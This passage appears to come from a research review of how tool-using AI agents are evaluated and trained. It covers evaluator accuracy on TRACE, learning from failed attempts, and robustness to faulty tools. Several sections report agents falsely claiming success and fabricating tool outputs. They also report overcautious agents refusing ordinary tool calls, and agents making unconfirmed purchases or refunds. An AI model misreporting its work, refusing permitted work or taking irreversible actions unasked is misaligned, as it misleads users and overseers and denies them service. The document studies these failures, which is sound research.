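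Natural failures have their own biases because they depend on which agents produced them. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 131 airline conversations from τ-bench that the benchmark had counted as successes although the agent had violated a rule or misinformed the customer. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, 78% of the violations concerned the airline's policy, while for Mistral-Large-3, 55% were unfaithful statements about policy or data, including wrong refund calculations and invented flight details. An evaluator tested only on conversations from one of these models could look better or worse than it is on conversations from the other. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) likewise found that a judge's error rate can vary with the agent, and in one comparison on τ-bench a judge confidently chose the worse of two agents. TRACE faces the same risk because two models wrote all its conversations.

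Even natural failures can arise partly from artificial conditions. For the software tasks in TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues limited the length of the agent's output and forced it to explore, partly to provoke more errors. The customers in τ-bench are language models, so they may react differently from people when they notice a mistake.

Researchers could build on the airline conversations in *Beyond Task Completion* to collect natural hard negatives. The benchmark records the final state of the database, and people can check the agent's steps and statements against the policy and the tool results. Together, these reveal both changes that never happened and rules that the agent ignored. To cover rare faults, a researcher could run the same tasks with an unreliable tool, pair each run with a fault-free one, and let the simulated customer continue to the end. The resulting dataset would include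 user reactions, as TRACE does, along with the known state of the world, which TRACE lacks. Like the other datasets, it would still contain no conversations between real users and tool-using agents.

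## What is missed when mostly successful conversations are tested

If TRACE, the dataset by Shourya and colleagues, contained only its 182 good conversations, SPUR and G-Eval would both score 100%, SCOPE 98% and the reward model 82%. An evaluator that labeled every conversation "good" without reading it would also score 100%.

On the failing conversations, the order is reversed, with the reward model finding the most and SPUR the fewest. (The figures for SPUR, G-Eval and SCOPE here and below are for the versions that use Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

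### The best evaluator when failures are rare

A test set made up mostly of failures has the opposite problem. A method that labels every conversation "failing" scores 68% on TRACE, about the same as SPUR, but would be useless to a company where one conversation in twenty fails.

Suppose such a company has 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are failing. The share of failures that each evaluator would catch follows from its published precision (P) and recall (R) for good conversations. The calculation is the one already used for SCOPE. In general, the number of TRACE's failing conversations that an evaluator misses is:

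missed = R × 182 × (1 − P)/P

SPUR has a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 1.00 on successful conversations. It therefore labels all 182 successful conversations in the test set correctly, but it also labels about 175 of the 384 failures (182 × 0.49/0.51), or 45.5%, as successful. At that rate, it would miss about 23 of the company's 50 failures and catch about 27. It would raise no false alarms on the company's 950 successful conversations, because its recall on successes is 1.00.

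| Evaluator | P | R | Failures caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 | Alarms that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SPUR | 0.51 | 1.00 | 27 | 0 | 100% | 97.7% |
| G-Eval | 0.59 | 1.00 | 34 | 0 | 100% | 98.4% |
| SCOPE | 0.61 | 0.98 | 35 | 19 | 65% | 96.6% |
| Reward model | 0.71 | 0.82 | 42 | 171 | 20% | 82.1% |
| Always "good" | – | – | 0 | 0 | – | 95.0% |
| Always "failing" | – | – | 50 | 950 | 5% | 5.0% |

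Of the four real evaluators, the reward model is the most accurate on TRACE but the least accurate here, where its accuracy is lower than that of an evaluator that never flags a failure. It still catches more failures than the other three.

Compared with G-Eval, the reward model catches about 8.5 more failures and raises 171 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if missing a failure is more than about 20 times as bad as checking a good conversation unnecessarily. If half of the 1,000 conversations were failing, it would catch about 85 more failures and raise 90 more false alarms, and the two mistakes would only have to be about equally bad. A bank might well consider a missed failure 20 times as bad when handling money transfers, but a film recommendation service probably wouldn't.

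These estimates assume that the company's conversations resemble TRACE's, which is doubtful for both failing and good conversations. If all 50 failures were hidden from the user, SPUR would catch one and the reward model 35. SPUR made no errors on TRACE's good conversations, but it probably would on the company's, because none of TRACE's contains a complaint and real customers do complain about justified refusals. The reward model's cut-off suits TRACE, where most conversations are failing. A company with few failures would choose a cut-off that gives fewer false alarms and more misses.

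### How agents behave after a mistake

A test that restores the correct history after every turn can't show what an agent does after its own mistake. Noorain and colleagues found that small models lose much of their accuracy when they have to continue from their own history.

Small models may do badly here partly because they copy text already in the conversation. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The record of a failed call made the models more likely to try that call again, raising its probability within a fixed list of candidates from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most probable text, they repeated the failed call word for word on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure.

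Replacing the text of the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. These models are tiny by current standards, so the result may not apply to the agents companies use.

### Training with and without failed attempts

Records of failure could also serve as training data. Most developers discard them, and the experiments disagree about how much is lost.

*Learning From Failure* (2024), which Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) later published as *NAT*, had GPT-3.5 attempt about 7,000 school maths problems with a calculator, three times each. This produced roughly 9,000 successful and 12,000 failed attempts. Two small models then learned to imitate either the successes alone or the successes plus 10,000 failures. In one version, a different prompt marked the failed attempts, and at test time the models received only the prompt for successes. These are the average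 scores on four maths tests:

| Model and number of successes | Successes only | With unmarked failures | With marked failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-2 7B, 2,000 | 55.9% | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, 5,000 | 64.2% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaMA-2 13B, 2,000 | 65.2% | 66.5% | 67.7% |
| LLaMA-2 13B, 5,000 | 70.8% | 69.1% | 71.3% |

Failures helped most when the model was small and successes were scarce. With the larger model and 5,000 successes, marked failures added only half a point and unmarked ones lowered the score. The quality of the failures mattered even more. When they came from a weaker model instead of GPT-3.5, they lowered the 7B model's score by 3.2 points with 2,000 successes and 6.2 points with 5,000.

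The wording of the markers made almost no difference. Scores were 63.6% with "correct" and "incorrect", 64.0% with two random strings, and 63.3% when the researchers swapped the labels so that failed attempts were marked "correct". The models probably learned from the parts of a failed attempt that were right, such as breaking a problem into steps, rather than learning what to avoid.

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, makes direct use of those parts by changing the request to fit what the agent did. If a user wanted a free hour on Thursday and the agent found one on Wednesday, the attempt becomes a correct example for the request "Find me a free hour on Wednesday." Two language models have to agree that the new request fits. Ding compared this with other ways of using attempts at ToolBench tasks:

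| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 44.6% | 53.2% |
| Failed attempts, unmarked | 54.8% | 61.4% |
| Failed attempts, marked as failed | 55.6% | 62.1% |
| Successful attempts only | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| Successes paired with failures at the same task | 64.8% | 71.0% |
| AgentHER | 72.6% | 75.4% |

Failures were less useful than successes when the models simply imitated them, but they helped when Ding paired or relabelled them. Some of AgentHER's advantage may come from having more data. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.8% with successes only and 26.5% with AgentHER. It still scored 20.4% when the failed attempts were labelled with random requests that did not fit them, so 2.6 of the 8.7 points did not depend on the requests fitting the attempts.

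The method also helps little with tool failures. These made up a quarter of the failed ToolBench attempts, but relabelling them improved results by only 1.8 points, because an agent can do little right when a tool crashes.

Another approach is preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse next step after the same history. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* took these pairs from ToolBench's search trees. If ChatGPT tried one API, gave up, went back and succeeded with another, the second API is the better step. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss:

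loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better)/p₀(better)) − log(p(worse)/p₀(worse))])

Here p is a step's probability in the model during training, p₀ is its probability before preference training, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant β, which controls how far the model may move from its starting point, was 0.5. At the start, p equals p₀ and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better step and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.386. Multiplying by β gives 0.693, σ(0.693) is 2/3, and the loss falls to 0.405.

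The average pass rate rose from 53% to 65%, and the average search fell from 32.1 steps to 22.6. Three other base models improved by 8 to 18 points. But in these main results, an attempt passes if it ends in a final answer without words such as "sorry" or "apologize". An agent would therefore fail if it apologised because both Houston weather services were down, but pass if it invented a forecast. The trained model may partly have learned to finish rather than give up. When ChatGPT compared the trained model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers, the model's win rate rose only from 61% to 65%.

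### Experiments in which failures did not help

*TL-Training* (2024) reports that imitating faulty calls makes a model more likely to produce them. It therefore keeps these calls in the training examples but prevents the model from learning from them.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, ran a more careful comparison with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They built an artificial office with 18 tools and an online shop whose 17 tools never appear in training. Four versions of the model shared the same initial training, then trained for another 300 steps. The control received only good examples. The other three also received bad actions to avoid, one through DPO, one through unlikelihood training and one through negative preference optimisation (NPO). The last two methods directly lower an action's probability.

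| Version | Harder office tasks | Online shop | Unconfirmed purchases, refunds and cancellations | Irrelevant BFCL requests declined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Control, good examples only | 81.3% | 83.7% | 24 | 77.5% |
| Unlikelihood | 77.8% | 62.9% | 16 | 66.2% |
| NPO | 77.4% | 71.3% | 16 | 58.3% |
| DPO | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 | 69.2% |

None of the three beat the control on types of task it had not been trained on. Performance fell most where an action to avoid resembled a correct one. For instance, the bad examples included calling a tool once per item when a single call would do. After unlikelihood training, success at putting several items in the shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%.

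Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that most of the learning comes from positive examples. That is a fair conclusion about task success, but the DPO version made far fewer purchases, refunds and cancellations without asking the user. A company that cares most about avoiding irreversible mistakes might prefer that version.

These results don't necessarily contradict the gains on ToolBench. The control already performed well, most of the bad examples came from rules rather than real searches, and success depended on the final state, which an invented answer can't improve.

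Two further studies trained agents with faulty tools using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), this training improved robustness by 6.3 points on shop tasks that the model had not practised. Without any training, giving the model structured information about recovery while it worked improved robustness by 16.8 points. Combining the two improved it by 20.7 points.

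In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), practice with altered tools reduced failures after temporary errors from 808 to 702. Cases where the agent left out a needed call fell from about 380 to 240, but cases where it made a wrong call rose from about 428 to 462. In some of the cases with an omitted call, the agent had instead suggested that the user try again later, which is unhelpful after a temporary error but reasonable if the tool stays broken.

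### Whether the ranking of models changes

The reversal among TRACE's evaluators is the clearest change in order. For agents, the evidence is mixed.

Zheng and colleagues found that three of their seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen-Plus, completed every undisturbed task, and the weakest completed 92.7%. With disturbances, scores ranged from 66.4% to 76.6%. The researchers conclude that undisturbed success does not predict robustness, but the undisturbed scores differ too little to predict much from. Adding disturbances is still useful because it shows differences between models that an ordinary test can't, even if no model overtakes another.

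In ToolMaze, the ranking of two models depended on both tool errors and the prompt. With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro when the tools worked but behind it after temporary errors. When the prompt warned of possible failures, Claude led in both conditions.

Including cases where the model shouldn't call a tool can also change its ranking considerably. Of the six older models that Ross and colleagues tested on both When2Call and BFCL, GPT-4 Turbo came first on When2Call at deciding whether to call, ask or decline, but fifth on BFCL at making correct calls. The other five ranked in the same order relative to each other on both tests.

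Kovalenko and Redchych produced a more extreme case through training. Of their 12 versions of Qwen3-4B, the one with the highest accuracy on live BFCL requests (79.4%) declined the smallest share of irrelevant requests (36.2%). They had trained that version only against unnecessary refusals, so the result shows what a one-sided test can overlook, not how often ordinary models' rankings reverse between the two measures.

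### False reports of success

When an agent fails but reports success, the user doesn't know to do the job another way. A test without failures can't show whether an agent would admit a failure or hide it.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour under pressure, describes three such runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its query quota without deleting anything, yet reported that all eligible threads were gone. GLM 5.3 FlashX ran into authentication and API errors while returning an Amazon order, then made up tool outputs and return numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the requested additions in Spotify but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It marked the task complete without mentioning the removals.

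Everything in the Spotify report was true except the claim that the task was complete, so an evaluator would have to compare the report with the whole request to detect the failure.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often an agent's claim of completion contradicts the state of the environment. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%. In the parts of τ²-bench where only the agent can act, the rates were 44% to 52%, compared with 3% where another party can verify the agent's actions. Easier tasks had higher rates, because agents declared them finished after a quick look.

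Language models used as judges tended to accept the agents' claims of success. In τ²-bench, they treated a confident closing message as evidence of success. In AppWorld, a set of simulated applications, they did the same with long sequences of actions, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing. A detector based on the sequence of API calls did much better in AppWorld. On tasks outside its training data, its AUROC was 0.95, meaning it would rank a false success as more suspicious than a run that wasn't one about 95% of the time.

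These cases are strong evidence that widely used models can report success after a failed action. But they all come from tests whose designers chose the tasks and the pressure, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens to customers. To measure that, a company would have to compare its agent's claims with the company's records of what changed.

The problem may also occur outside tests, because Sethi and colleagues examined nine prompts from production frameworks and found that none specified what an agent should do when a tool fails.

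### The danger of rewarding caution

Adding negative cases can also make agents and evaluators worse, if the cases reward refusing or raising an alarm regardless of the situation.

Kovalenko and Redchych discovered this by accident. Their first training set included public tool-use data in which assistants often wrote that they lacked access to a tool. About 780 of the sampled conversations contained such phrases. After training, the model's accuracy on BFCL's ordinary calls fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. The model answered 374 of 400 simple Python requests without making a call, and in 255 of those answers it denied having access to the tool it had just been given.

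Two of their other measurements did not show the damage. The model solved at least 99% of the practice office's test tasks, and its score for declining irrelevant requests rose from 88.8% to 95.8%. On a benchmark made only of cases where the model should make no call, the damage would have looked like progress. Phi-4-mini likewise scored 100% for declining on BFCL because BFCL's program could not read any of the model's calls.

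Removing the refusals from the training data restored accuracy on ordinary calls to 84.8%, but the model then declined only 75.0% of irrelevant requests. Kovalenko and Redchych next added examples in which the needed tool was missing. These did not help Qwen3-4B on BFCL's irrelevant requests, and they made a smaller model, Falcon3-3B, almost stop using unfamiliar tools. In the online shop, its calls fell from 6.2 per task to 0.01. It committed no safety violations, but its success rate fell from 35.4% to 17.4%.

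Examples worked better when they included a tool that looked suitable but could not do the job. With these examples, Qwen3-4B declined more of the irrelevant requests (89.6%) and became more accurate on ordinary calls. But a test of refusals would not have shown that the model also became worse at asking before irreversible actions. It made 64 unconfirmed purchases, refunds and cancellations in the shop, up from 24.

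So excessive caution is a risk, but not an inevitable one. *Bench2Robust* found no measurable loss on tasks with working tools. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that honesty and usefulness can improve together. Its 100 tasks fix the tool's failure in advance and measure both unsupported claims and useful recovery. Across the three conditions, the rate of fabricated details fell from 28.3% to 14.3% and 0.8%, while useful responses rose from 74.9% to 89.2% and 98.8%. An agent that simply refused would have fabricated little but given few useful responses.

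An overcautious evaluator reports errors that aren't there. Hamad and colleagues note that avoiding these false alarms may matter more in practice than finding every error. ToolCritic's most common false alarm was that the assistant had hesitated to call a tool although it had all the details. An agent that acted on this feedback could end up calling the tool too early.
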